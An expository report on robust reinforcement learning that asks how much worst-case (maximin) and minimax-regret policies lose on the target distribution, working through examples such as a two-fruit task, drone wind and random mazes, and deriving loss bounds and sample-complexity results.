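# Can worst-case robust policies stay near-optimal on the target distribution?

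## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. The usual aim is a high average reward in one setting. In robust reinforcement learning, the designer instead specifies a range of settings that the agent might meet and looks for behaviour that still does well in the worst of them. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) gives the usual reason for doing this, which is that an agent that learned in an ideal model can fail badly after a small change in the task or the surroundings, and such failures have serious consequences in autonomous driving, clinical trials or investment.

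Yet the agent will mostly work under ordinary conditions. In *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) give the example of a drone flying through uncertain wind. The wind does not depend on how the drone flies, so a controller that plans only for the most damaging wind may be too cautious. The question is how much that caution reduces performance in ordinary wind, and when the reduction stays below a limit the designer has set.

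### Decisions, policies and return

The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these chances don't also depend on anything earlier. For the drone, the state could be its position and speed, the action could be a motor setting, and the transition probabilities would reflect the effect of the wind.

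A policy, written π, is the agent's complete rule for choosing actions. It may be deterministic, with one fixed action per state, or randomised. It may depend only on the current state or on everything that has happened so far. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that randomised policies are awkward in practice, since a doctor would have trouble explaining that a treatment was chosen at random. Robust policies are still often randomised, including both of those in the example below.

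The return adds up the rewards of a whole run, with later rewards counting for less:

V(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on. E is the average over the randomness in the policy and the transitions. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can have a return above 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in this case. A loss of 0.5 would be small relative to 10, but it would be half the maximum return in a task where that maximum is 1.

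### The target distribution and the uncertainty set

The target distribution is the environment, or the distribution over environments, in which people will ordinarily use the policy and judge it. Sometimes it is a single model. An engineer estimates the transition probabilities from data and treats that best guess, the nominal model, as the ordinary case. In other problems there is a whole family of environments, such as mazes with different walls or roads with different patches of ice. One fully specified member of the family is a level, written θ, and the target distribution gives the probability of each level. V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π on level θ, and

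J(π) = the average of V(π; θ) when θ comes from the target distribution.

If the target is one model, J(π) is simply the return in that model.

The uncertainty set is the set of environment models against which the designer takes the worst case. A common recipe starts from the nominal model and admits every model within some distance of it. Suppose that the nominal model gives a gust a 10% chance of pushing the drone off course. A set with a radius of five percentage points then admits every chance from 5% to 15%. Data can guide the radius: Grand-Clément suggests setting it separately for each transition, according to how often that transition occurs in the data. The set lists what is plausible and attaches no probabilities to its members. (Much of the theory also requires the set to be rectangular, meaning that the worst case for one state does not constrain the worst case for another.)

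The worst-case return of a policy is its lowest expected return across the models in the set. Researchers usually describe the search for a policy with a high worst-case return as a game. The designer picks a policy, and then an opponent called Nature picks the model in the set that gives that policy its lowest expected return. In the basic version, Nature picks one model before the first step and keeps it for the whole run. The game expresses a guarantee that covers every model in the set, and it doesn't assume that the world is hostile.

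Three different things can vary between ordinary and bad conditions:

- The dynamics, meaning the transition probabilities. The drone's motors respond as usual, but the wind is stronger than in the nominal model.
- The level drawn. The drone gets a harder course, perhaps one that the target distribution rarely produces.
- The agent's observations. The drone and the wind are as they always were, but the altimeter gives a wrong reading and the policy acts on it.

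The distinction between dynamics and levels is partly conventional, because a level also fixes transition probabilities. Work on dynamics tends to start from one nominal model and a set of models around it, while work on levels tends to start from a family of levels and a distribution over it. Rewards can also be uncertain, a case that Grand-Clément considers somewhat easier than uncertain transitions.

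Test suites differ in which of these they cover. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library and benchmark, compares itself with earlier suites by counting how many of four components of the decision process each one disturbs. By its count, ODRL disturbs one, RRLS two, the RWRL Suite three and Robust-Gymnasium all four, and of these only the RWRL Suite also tests delays. Two agents with good robustness scores from different suites may therefore have withstood different disturbances.

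### Target loss and the three goals

Let J⋆ be the highest J(π) that any available policy can reach. The target loss of a policy is what it leaves on the table under ordinary conditions:

L(π) = J⋆ − J(π)

The loss L(π) is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the policy π is optimal on the target. A policy is ε-optimal on the target if L(π) ≤ ε. When the target is a distribution over levels, *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) calls this property ε-Bayes optimality.

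The robust literature uses a nearly identical phrase with a different meaning. Chi and colleagues define an "ε-optimal robust policy" as one whose worst-case return is within ε of the best achievable worst-case return. A theorem that bounds the number of samples needed to learn such a policy doesn't bound its target loss. Even when ε is zero, the policy can be far from optimal on the target.

A designer can pursue any of three goals:

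- Maximise expected return on the target, that is, find the π with the highest J(π). A policy that someone computes or trains for this purpose alone is a non-robust baseline.
- Maximise worst-case return, that is, find the π for which the minimum of V(π; θ) over the uncertainty set is highest. The result is a maximin policy.
- Minimise worst-case regret. The regret of π on level θ is the return of the best policy for that level minus the return of π there, or G(π; θ) = max V(·; θ) − V(π; θ). A minimax-regret policy makes the largest of these regrets as small as possible.

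Regret and target loss are both shortfalls from a best policy, and they are easy to mix up. Regret compares the policy with a specialist for one particular level. Target loss compares it with the one policy that does best on average over the target. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove how the two relate. If the agent can see which level it is on, a single policy can imitate every specialist, and the average regret over the target equals the target loss. If the agent cannot see the level, then

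average regret = target loss + irreducible regret,

where the irreducible regret is the average regret that even the best available policy must incur, because it does not know which specialist to imitate.

### A worked example with two fruits

In a task from Jiang and colleagues, an agent must eat either an apple or a banana, only one of which is correct. The reward is 3 for a correct apple, 10 for a correct banana, and 0 for the wrong fruit. On the target distribution, the apple is correct with probability 0.7 and the banana with probability 0.3. The agent gets no clue before it eats. The correct fruit is therefore a hidden parameter, a feature of the environment that the agent cannot determine from its observations, so it must act on probabilities. The robust policies below follow from these rewards by arithmetic.

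There are two levels, "apple correct" and "banana correct", and a policy comes down to one number, the probability x of eating the apple. It earns 3x on average when the apple is correct and 10(1 − x) when the banana is. Its return on the target is

J(x) = 0.7 × 3x + 0.3 × 10(1 − x) = 3 − 0.9x.

This falls as x rises, so the best policy on the target has x = 0. This policy always eats the banana and earns J⋆ = 3.0. It is wrong seven times out of ten, but a correct banana gives more than three times the reward of a correct apple. Always eating the apple would earn 2.1.

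The maximin policy makes the smaller of 3x and 10(1 − x) as large as possible. One expression rises with x and the other falls, so the smaller of them peaks where the two are equal:

3x = 10 − 10x, which gives x = 10/13, or about 0.77.

This policy earns 30/13, about 2.31, whichever fruit is correct, so it earns the same on the target whatever the probabilities are. Its target loss is about 0.69. It eats the apple most of the time to guard against the level with the small prize, and so forgoes most of the large prize.

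For the minimax-regret policy, the starting point is what a specialist would earn: 3 when the apple is correct and 10 when the banana is. The regrets are 3 − 3x and 10 − 10(1 − x) = 10x. The larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

3 − 3x = 10x, which gives x = 3/13, or about 0.23.

The return on the target is 3 − 0.9 × 3/13, about 2.79, and the target loss is about 0.21. With ε = 0.25, this policy is ε-optimal on the target and the maximin policy is not. With ε = 0.1, neither policy is.

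| Policy | Chance of apple | Return if apple correct | Return if banana correct | Largest regret | Return on target | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always banana | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 3/13 | 0.69 | 7.69 | 2.31 | 2.79 | 0.21 |
| Maximin | 10/13 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 7.69 | 2.31 | 0.69 |
| Always apple | 1 | 3 | 0 | 10.00 | 2.10 | 0.90 |

We can check these figures with the identity from Abdel Sadek and colleagues. An agent that could see the correct fruit would average 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.1. The best agent without that knowledge earns 3.0, so the irreducible regret is 2.1. The minimax-regret policy has a regret of 2.31 on both levels, so its average regret is also 2.31. Subtracting the irreducible regret gives the target loss, 2.31 − 2.1 = 0.21.

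In the table, the minimax-regret policy loses less on the target than the maximin policy, but this order can reverse. Neither robust calculation used the probability 0.7, so both policies would stay the same if the apple were correct 90% of the time. The best policy on the target would then be to always eat the apple, for a return of 2.7. The maximin policy would lose 0.39 against that, and the minimax-regret policy would lose 1.31. If the apple were correct with probability 10/13, every policy would earn the same return on the target, so the loss would be zero for both. The target loss depends on how well a policy chosen without regard to the target probabilities happens to fit them.

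The loss also depends on which policies are available. If the agent may not randomise, its largest regret is 3 with the banana and 10 with the apple, so minimax regret selects the banana, which is optimal on the original target.

Memory can matter even more, as an example from Grand-Clément shows. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, and the agent then returns to the start. The uncertainty set contains two models, one for each assignment of actions to outcomes. Among policies without memory, tossing a fair coin at every visit gives the best worst case, earning about 2.37 with γ = 0.9. A policy with memory can toss the coin once, learn from the resulting state which action is good, and choose that action from then on. It earns about 4.29, while an agent that knew the model from the start would earn about 4.74.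 Whichever model is the target, the robust policy without memory has a target loss of 2.37, compared with 0.45 for the one with memory. Memory can't help the fruit agent, because its run ends after it eats once.

A loss stated as a percentage of the optimal return can change even when no decision does. A loss of 0.21 is about 7% of the optimum of 3.0. If the agent gets an extra reward of 10 for finishing the task, whichever fruit it eats, the optimum rises to 13.0 and the same loss is 1.6%. A loss stated in units of return avoids this problem, but it still changes if the rewards are rescaled.

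### Optimum, baseline and drop under disturbance

Papers on robustness report three comparisons that can each seem to measure how much performance a policy loses by being robust. The first is the target loss, which is the gap between the robust policy and the optimum on the target distribution. The second is the gap between the robust policy and a trained non-robust baseline. The third is the drop in a single policy's return when conditions get worse. This report covers only the first two.

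The drop and the target loss can rank policies in opposite orders. The maximin fruit policy earns 2.31 on both levels, so no change in the odds can lower its return. Its drop is zero, but it gives up 0.69 on the target. The always-banana policy has no target loss, but its return falls from 3.0 to 1.0 if the chance of a correct apple rises from 0.7 to 0.9. In an extreme case, a drone that never takes off has a return that does not drop in bad weather. A flat curve of return against disturbance is good evidence of stability, but the return at zero disturbance still needs to be compared with a benchmark.

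In experiments that something is usually a trained baseline, because for large problems nobody can compute J⋆. The target loss then splits into two parts:

J⋆ − J(robust) = [J⋆ − J(baseline)] + [J(baseline) − J(robust)]

In a small model that a computer can solve exactly, the baseline is optimal, so the first bracket is zero. With trained neural networks, the first bracket can be the larger of the two. Jiang and colleagues trained an agent on fruit levels drawn straight from the target distribution, and its return levelled off near 1.0, although always choosing the banana would have earned 3.0. A robust agent that scored 1.2 would beat that baseline and still have a target loss of 1.8. The second bracket would then be negative, as it is when robust training is reported to have "improved" ordinary performance. Such an improvement is possible only if the baseline was suboptimal, because no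 policy can score above J⋆ on the target.

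## How much a robust policy can lose on the target, and what bounds the loss

A designer can compute a maximin policy without knowing the target distribution, yet the policy's loss on the target has an upper limit whenever the target model belongs to the uncertainty set. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) uses a term from operations research, Bertsimas and Sim's "price of robustness", for the performance that a robust solution loses in the nominal scenario by hedging against all the others. When the target is a single nominal model, that price is the target loss.

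### A bound in two lines

Let W(π) be the worst-case return of a policy π. Let π_N be an optimal policy on the target (the non-robust optimum) and π_R a maximin policy. The target is one of the models over which Nature minimises, so every policy π earns at least W(π) on it. The maximin policy also has the highest worst-case return of any policy. Therefore

J(π_R) ≥ W(π_R) ≥ W(π_N), and so

J⋆ − J(π_R) ≤ J⋆ − W(π_R) ≤ J(π_N) − W(π_N).

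The last expression is the amount by which the non-robust optimum degrades in its own worst case. If the best policy for ordinary wind loses 0.3 in the worst wind the designer considers, a maximin policy loses at most 0.3 in ordinary wind. The designer can check this before computing any robust policy, because it only requires evaluating π_N. Once a solver has found π_R, the bound J⋆ − W(π_R) is also available and is at least as tight. With J⋆ = 8.0 and W(π_R) = 7.6, the target loss is at most 0.4, even if W(π_N) = 2.0.

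The proof works for uncertainty sets of any shape, runs of any length, and policies with or without memory, as long as π_N and π_R come from the same policy class. It also covers a target distribution over levels if every level with positive probability is in the set, because an average cannot be lower than the minimum. If the solver only gets within δ of the best worst-case return, the limit on the loss rises by δ.

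A larger uncertainty set lowers W(π_R), so the limit J⋆ − W(π_R) can only go up. The loss itself can go down. Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions, with these rewards:

| Action | Target | Bad model 1 | Bad model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If the set contains the target and bad model 1, the maximin choice is B, which guarantees 0.4 and loses 0.5 on the target. Adding bad model 2 changes the maximin choice to C, which guarantees 0.2 and loses only 0.2 on the target, even though the limit on the loss rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

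### How close the loss can come to the limit

Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0.01, while a risky action gives 1 on the target and 0 in the worst case. The non-robust optimum chooses the risky action, and its value falls by 1 between the target and the worst case, so the limit on the robust policy's loss is 1. Any chance of taking the risky action lowers the guaranteed reward below 0.01, so the maximin policy always chooses the safe action and loses 0.99 on the target. If the agent faces the same choice at every step, with γ = 0.9, the loss is 9.9 out of a maximum of 10. No better general limit exists without more information about the problem.

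The example also depends on the safe action having a low reward. If that reward is 0.99, the non-robust optimum degrades as much as before, but the maximin policy loses only 0.01 on the target. The bound J⋆ − W(π_R) also falls, from 0.99 to 0.01. It equals the loss whenever the maximin policy's return on the target equals its worst-case return.

The risky action also ranges from certain success to certain failure across the uncertainty set, and few designers would allow so large a change. A small uncertainty set should cause a smaller loss on the target, and how much smaller depends on how long the agent takes to recover from a setback.

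### A limit from the size of the set and the cost of a setback

Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, give a limit of this kind for the undiscounted average reward per step over an endless run. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The uncertainty set is a ball in total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution over next states into another. The set of gust probabilities described earlier has a radius of 0.05. σ is the largest radius at any state and action.

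The cost of a setback enters through a quantity called the nominal bias span, H₀. Take a model with two states. In the good state the agent earns 1 per step and stays there. In the bad state it earns nothing, and at each step it has a 20% chance of getting back to the good state, so the return takes five steps on average. The long-run average is 1 from either starting point, but an agent that starts in the bad state collects five units less on the way. H₀ is the largest difference of this sort between any two states, under optimal behaviour in the nominal model, so here it is 5. (Yang and colleagues set it to 1 if it would otherwise be smaller.)

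Let ρ⋆ be the best average reward in the nominal model. Their Proposition 2 states that at least one nominally optimal policy π satisfies

ρ⋆ − σH₀ ≤ worst-case average reward of π ≤ best worst-case average reward ≤ ρ⋆.

The proof starts from an equation that holds in every state s when the agent takes the nominally optimal action:

ρ⋆ + h(s) = r(s) + average of h over the next states.

Here r(s) is the immediate reward, and h(s) is the bias, which measures how good a starting point s is. Nature can now move at most σ of the probability. The most harmful move takes it from the next state with the highest bias to the one with the lowest, which reduces the average on the right by at most σH₀. So, whichever model Nature picks,

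ρ⋆ − σH₀ + h(s) ≤ r(s) + average of h over the next states.

Averaging both sides over the states that the agent visits in the long run cancels the bias terms, so the average reward is at least ρ⋆ − σH₀.

The proposition describes how a nominally optimal policy does in bad conditions, and combined with the basic bound it also limits how much a robust policy loses in ordinary conditions. On the nominal model, a robust optimal policy earns at least its worst-case average, which is at least ρ⋆ − σH₀, so its target loss is at most σH₀. With σ = 0.01 and H₀ = 5, it loses at most 0.05 per step. If the best nominal average is 0.8, the robust policy earns at least 0.75 per step and loses at most about 50 units over 1,000 steps. With the same radius and H₀ = 100, the bound is 1, which gives no information when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

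The two-state model shows that the loss can come close to this limit. If the ordinary action in the good state has a radius of 0.01, the agent drops into the bad state 1% of the time in the worst case. It then spends 0.20/0.21 of its time in the good state and earns about 0.952 per step on average. If a second action in the good state gives a reward of 0.953 with no risk of dropping into the bad state, the maximin policy takes it. This gains less than 0.001 per step in the worst case but loses 0.047 per step on the nominal model, where the limit is 0.05.

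The same argument gives two more bounds. If the target is some other model in the set, no policy can average more than ρ⋆ + σH₀ there, so the target loss is at most 2σH₀, or 0.10 with these numbers. For the discounted return, the loss is at most γσD/(1 − γ), where D is the difference between the optimal returns from the best and worst starting states. With γ = 0.9, σ = 0.01 and D = 5, this bound is 0.45, in a task where the return cannot exceed 10.

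Yang and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions and known rewards. They also assume that, for every fixed policy and every model in the set, the agent ends up in the same group of recurring states wherever it starts. This "unichain" assumption excludes many irreversible failures. Suppose a flying drone earns 1 per step and never crashes in the nominal model, but the set allows a crash probability of 0.001 per step. A crashed drone stays crashed and earns nothing. In the worst case the drone eventually crashes, so flying has a long-run average of zero. If staying on the ground earns 0.01 per step, staying there is the maximin policy, and it loses 0.99 per step on the nominal model even though the radius is only 0.001. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, however, the worst-case return from flying falls only from 10 to about 9.9, so the maximin policy is to fly.

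### What robust learning costs in samples

The limits above assume that the nominal model is known. In practice, a program has to estimate it, and theorists usually assume the program has a generative model, which Chi and colleagues describe as a simulator that takes any state and action and returns an independent random next state. The sample complexity is the number of queries the program needs.

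Yang and colleagues ask how many queries it takes to find a policy whose worst-case average reward is within ε of the best possible. (This ε measures worst-case return, so it is not the target loss.) Let S and A be the numbers of states and actions, and let H_σ be the robust counterpart of H₀, which measures the cost of a setback when Nature keeps choosing the worst transitions. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they find that the required number of queries is

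- SA × min(H₀, H_σ) / ε² when ε is above roughly σH₀ (high tolerance);
- SA × [min(H₀, H_σ) + σH_σ²] / ε² when ε is below roughly σH₀ (low tolerance).

With high tolerance, planning for the estimated nominal model is enough, because a nominal optimum is within σH₀ of the best worst-case return. Even then, planning for the robust problem needs fewer samples if H_σ is smaller than H₀. With low tolerance, planning must account for the perturbation, which adds the term σH_σ². For σ = 0.01 and H₀ = 5, the boundary between the two cases is near ε = 0.05. Below it, the bracketed sum H₀ + σH_σ² is 5 + 4 = 9 if H_σ is 20, and 5 + 100 = 105 if H_σ is 100. Both values of H_σ can occur, since Yang and colleagues prove that any pair of values for H₀ and H_σ is possible. They also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid the extra term on every problem.

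The same inequalities limit the target loss of the learned policy to σH₀ + ε. More queries reduce ε but not σH₀. In the low-tolerance regime σH₀ is the larger part, so a designer who wants a lower limit has to shrink the set. Data can justify this when the set only accounts for estimation error. An estimate of a 10% probability has a standard error of 0.03 after 100 observations and 0.003 after 10,000, so a hundredfold increase in data divides both the radius and the limit by ten. If the set also covers real changes in the environment, such as stronger wind next winter, data about the present can't justify a smaller radius.

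In simulations, Yang and colleagues varied the ratio σH₀/ε from 0.2 to 2 and ran an algorithm that does not take H₀ or H_σ as input. As the ratio rose, the algorithm moved from nominal to robust policies and stayed within the required worst-case accuracy, while the nominal policy got worse.

Earlier results suggested that robust learning needs far more samples than ordinary learning. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, Panaganti and Kalathil (2022) proved that on the order of S²A/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) queries suffice for discounted return and total variation sets. The best result they knew for ordinary learning was SA/((1 − γ)³ε²), which is smaller by a factor of S/(1 − γ), or 1,000 for a problem with 100 states and γ = 0.9. They noted that the extra factors came from a step in their proof and might not be necessary. According to Yang and colleagues, Shi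 and colleagues have since found that discounted robust learning can need fewer samples than ordinary learning if the radius is the same at every state and action. Yang and colleagues allow smaller radii at some states and actions, and they attribute their different conclusion to how the set is specified.

### How the non-robust optimum does in the worst case

Even when a robust policy loses little on the target, a policy that is optimal on the nominal model can still do badly in the worst case. Panaganti and Kalathil state in Theorem 4 that the worst-case return of such a non-robust policy can fall short of the best worst-case return by c/(1 − γ), for a positive constant c. Since the returns of any two policies differ by at most the order of 1/(1 − γ), they conclude that the non-robust policy can be as bad as an arbitrary one "in an order sense".

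Their proof uses two states, 0 and 1, and two moves, left and right. The agent starts in state 0, where moving left keeps it there with no reward and moving right takes it to state 1 with a penalty of 100γ/99. In state 1, moving right earns a reward of 1 on both models, but it keeps the agent in state 1 on the nominal model and sends it back to state 0 on the alternative model. The penalty is slightly larger than the discounted reward that follows it, so on the alternative model, always moving right loses a little on every round trip.

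With γ = 0.9, always moving right earns 8.09 on the nominal model and −0.048 on the alternative. The maximin policy stays in state 0 and earns 0 on both. It therefore gains 0.048 in the worst case and loses 8.09 on the nominal model, about 169 times as much. This ratio approaches 198 as γ approaches 1. Panaganti and Kalathil present the theorem as the reason for needing robust policies. That reasoning holds for a designer who cares only about the worst-case guarantee, but the same example is a strong argument against the maximin policy when the nominal model is the target.

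Other constructions show larger shortfalls in the worst case. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* that a nominally optimal policy can perform worse in the worst case than one that chooses uniformly at random, by a margin that does not vanish. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) allows more than one group of recurring states and compares nominal and robust planning on three models. The nominal policies had worst-case average rewards of −2, −1 and 0.1, while the best achievable values were 0, −0.075 and 0.4.

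In some problems the robust policy loses very little on the nominal model. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) treats systems that respond linearly to their controls, with a quadratic cost and an uncertain noise distribution. It measures the robust policy's extra nominal cost and the nominal policy's extra worst-case cost at a range of radii. The robust policy lowered the worst-case cost without substantially raising the nominal cost, which the paper calls surprising. A plausible reason is that the controls in such a system can change by small amounts, and a small departure from the minimum of a smooth cost function raises the cost only slightly. By contrast, the agent in the two-state example can only pay the fee or stay out, and randomizing between the two doesn't improve its guarantee.

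### The target on which a maximin policy is optimal

A maximin policy usually loses nothing on at least one target distribution. Each distribution over levels has a highest average return that any policy can achieve. If there are finitely many levels and policies may randomise, then by the minimax theorem the lowest of these maximum returns equals the best worst-case return, W⋆. A distribution that attains this minimum is called least favourable, and no policy averages more than W⋆ under it. A maximin policy earns at least W⋆ on every level, so it averages at least W⋆ and is exactly optimal when the target is the least favourable distribution. In the fruit example, that distribution makes the apple correct with probability 10/13.

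A designer can judge whether a maximin policy is sensible by looking at the least favourable distribution, which shows what someone would have to believe for the policy to be optimal. If the safe action returns 0.01 and the risky one returns 1 under the good model and 0 under the bad one, playing safe is optimal only if the bad model has a probability of at least 99%. In Panaganti and Kalathil's example, staying in state 0 is optimal only if the alternative model has a probability above 99%. An engineer who considers the nominal model the most likely should hesitate to use either policy for its ordinary return.

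If the target is close to the least favourable distribution, the loss is small. Let d be the fraction of the probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other, and let R be the difference between the target-optimal policy's highest and lowest returns across levels. Moving the probability changes that policy's average return by at most dR, and its average under the least favourable distribution is at most W⋆, so it averages at most W⋆ + dR on the target. The maximin policy averages at least W⋆ there, so the target loss is at most dR. For the fruit agent, d is 10/13 − 0.7, about 0.069, and R is 10, so its loss of about 0.69 equals the bound.

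### Rectangular sets and coupled sets

So far the size of the set has done most of the work, but its shape matters as well. If the set is rectangular, so that Nature's choices in different states are independent, a computer can solve the robust problem almost as it would solve an ordinary one, by repeatedly updating an estimate V of the return from each state:

V(s) ← the largest, over actions a, of r(s, a) + γ × (the lowest average of V over the next states that the set allows for s and a).

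The inner problem is small. For a total variation set, the solution moves probability σ from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one. Each round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the estimates converge.

The recursion assumes that Nature uses its whole allowance at every state at once, which is often implausible. For example, a drone might fly a route with ten legs. On each leg, the direct path gives a reward of 1 in calm air and 0 in a gust, while a sheltered path always gives 0.5. Rewards add up over the route, and the target has calm air on every leg. If the designer records only that any leg may have a gust, the set is rectangular and contains a model with gusts on all ten. The maximin policy then takes the sheltered path everywhere and earns 5 on the target, where the direct path would earn 10. If the designer knows that at most one leg can have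 a gust, the direct path is guaranteed to earn at least 9, so it becomes the maximin choice and loses nothing on the target.

The second set is coupled, because a gust on one leg rules out gusts on the others. Grand-Clément discusses such sets under the name "lightning does not strike twice". A rectangular worst case is also doubtful when estimation errors are independent. If each of ten estimates has a 5% chance of being off by its full allowance in the harmful direction, the chance of all ten being off that way is about one in ten trillion.

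Coupling can also link the actions within one state. In Grand-Clément's repeated choice between two actions, exactly one action is good, so tossing a coin guarantees some reward. A set that treats each action separately would also include a model in which both actions are bad. Every policy would then have a worst-case return of 0, and the maximin criterion would rank them all equally. Dong and colleagues distinguish (s, a)-rectangular sets, which treat every state and action separately, from s-rectangular sets, which separate only the states and can link the actions within each of them. Some deterministic policy is always optimal for an (s, a)-rectangular set, but the best policy for an s-rectangular set may have to randomise, as the coin-tossing agent does. For an agent that learns by acting in the nominal environment, without a simulator, their upper limit on the number of samples is A³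 times as high for the more general s-rectangular sets, or 64 times with four actions.

Sets that also couple different states can describe the world better, but they make the computation much harder. According to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), real uncertainties are often coupled across states, and an s-rectangular set can then make the solution too conservative. Yet for general convex sets, just computing the worst-case return of a given policy is strongly NP-hard, so no known method is reliably fast on large problems. Coupling in the costs alone can make even a rough approximation hard to find. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) encodes logic puzzles as decision problems whose transitions form an (s, a)-rectangular set and whose costs form a finite coupled set. For these problems, finding a policy within ε of the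 best worst case is NP-hard for every ε below γ²/(2(2 − γ)), which is about 0.37 when γ = 0.9.

The limit σH₀ still applies to a coupled set that fits inside a rectangular set of radius σ, because a smaller set cannot lower any policy's worst-case return. Coupling does not change this limit, but it lowers the limit J⋆ − W(π_R) from 5 to 1 on the drone route. Calculating that second limit requires the worst-case return, which is hard to compute. Yang and colleagues leave open how many samples coupled sets require.

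### Targets outside the uncertainty set

All these limits assume that a policy's return on the target is at least its worst-case return over the set, which may be false if the target lies outside the set. Suppose that action A returns 0.6 in the nominal model and 0.5 in the only other model in the set, while action B returns 1 and 0.4. The maximin policy takes A, and the limit on its loss is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. But if A returns 0 and B returns 1 on the target, the loss is 1, which is twice the limit and could not have been found using only the models in the set.

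A target slightly outside the set lowers the robust policy's average reward only a little if the policy recovers quickly from setbacks. The argument behind σH₀ also works for a fixed policy. If the target is within total variation distance d of some model in the set, the robust policy's average reward on the target falls below its average in that model by at most d times the policy's own bias span. H₀ can't replace that span in the bound, because it describes the nominal optimum, and the robust policy may recover more slowly.

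Enlarging the set until it surely contains the target avoids the problem but weakens the limit on the loss. Some experimenters choose the radius by trial. Panaganti and Kalathil computed robust policies for radii from 0.1 to 1.6 on FrozenLake, a grid game in which an agent must cross slippery ice without falling into the water. They then played 1,000 games in which the agent's action was random 10% to 50% of the time. A radius of 1.2 won most often at every level of disturbance. (Total variation distance as the paper defines it cannot exceed 1, so the experiment presumably used a different scale.) Because they played no games without random actions, they selected the radius for performance under disturbance and did not account for loss on the target.

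Some kinds of uncertainty set can exclude the real environment at any radius. Panaganti and Kalathil also study sets based on the chi-square and Kullback–Leibler distances, which compare the probability of each outcome with its nominal probability. Both distances are infinite if the real environment can produce an outcome that has probability zero under the nominal model. If a simulator has no motor failures, for example, no set of either kind around it includes one. A total variation set can include the failure because it allows probability to move to any state. Faulty sensors don't change the transition probabilities, so the limits for them (under "Perturbed observations") take another form.

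## Worst-case return and worst-case regret as training goals

A maximin policy loses at most J⋆ − W(π_R) on the target, where W(π_R) is its worst-case return. This bound is only useful if some policy does reasonably well on every level, and in a large family of levels there may be no such policy. Suppose a program generates mazes by placing walls at random, and a mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese. In some mazes the walls seal off the cheese, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0. By the maximin criterion, a mouse that never moves is then as good as one that solves every solvable maze. The bound is then J⋆, so a maximin policy may earn nothing on the target.

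In one of the random generators that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, about 18% of the mazes had no solution. Solvable levels can cause trouble too. The researchers prove that some maximin policies earn no more on any level than the best possible return on the hardest one. If that return is 0.2, a maximin policy may earn as little as 0.2 in a maze where 1 was possible.

The criterion can also rank a useless policy strictly above a useful one. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two levels. One policy earns 100 on the first level and −1 on the second, while another earns 0 on both. Maximin selects the policy that earns 0. If the first level makes up 99% of the target distribution, that policy's expected return is 98.99 lower than the other's.

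Training tends to make this worse. A common way to train for worst-case return is to let a second program, the adversary, choose levels on which the agent scores badly. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents this way, unsolvable mazes came to fill about 80% of the adversary's store in most runs, and the agents did badly on both ordinary and unusual mazes. A policy that solves every solvable maze would also have been a maximin policy, but an agent that almost never receives a reward has nothing to learn it from.

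Dennis and colleagues saw a similar collapse with a simulated one-legged hopping robot. Their adversary applied extra torques to the robot's joints, and its strength rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over 300 rounds of training. Once the adversary reached full strength, the robot's return fell to zero and stayed there. A designer can prevent this by capping the adversary's strength, but must find the right cap.

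### How regret treats an unsolvable level

In a sealed-off maze, the policy's return and the best possible return are both 0, so its regret is 0. The maze therefore doesn't affect the largest regret, and the policy's rank depends on its regret in other levels. In the two-level example, the policy that earns 0 everywhere has a regret of 100 on the first level. The other policy has a regret of 0 on the first level and 1 on the second, so its worst-case regret is only 1.

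The two criteria agree when the best possible return is the same on every level. If that return is M, regret is M minus the policy's return, so minimizing the largest regret is the same as maximizing the smallest return. The choice of criterion therefore matters only when the best possible return differs between levels, as it does with the two fruits.

Dennis and colleagues prove a stronger property for tasks where success and failure are clearly separated. Suppose every success earns between 75 and 100, every failure earns between −1 and 0, and some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. That policy's regret is at most 25 on a solvable level and at most 1 on an unsolvable one. A policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least 75. A minimax-regret policy must therefore succeed wherever success is possible. The argument works whenever the gap between the worst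 success and the best failure is larger than the spread of returns within either class.

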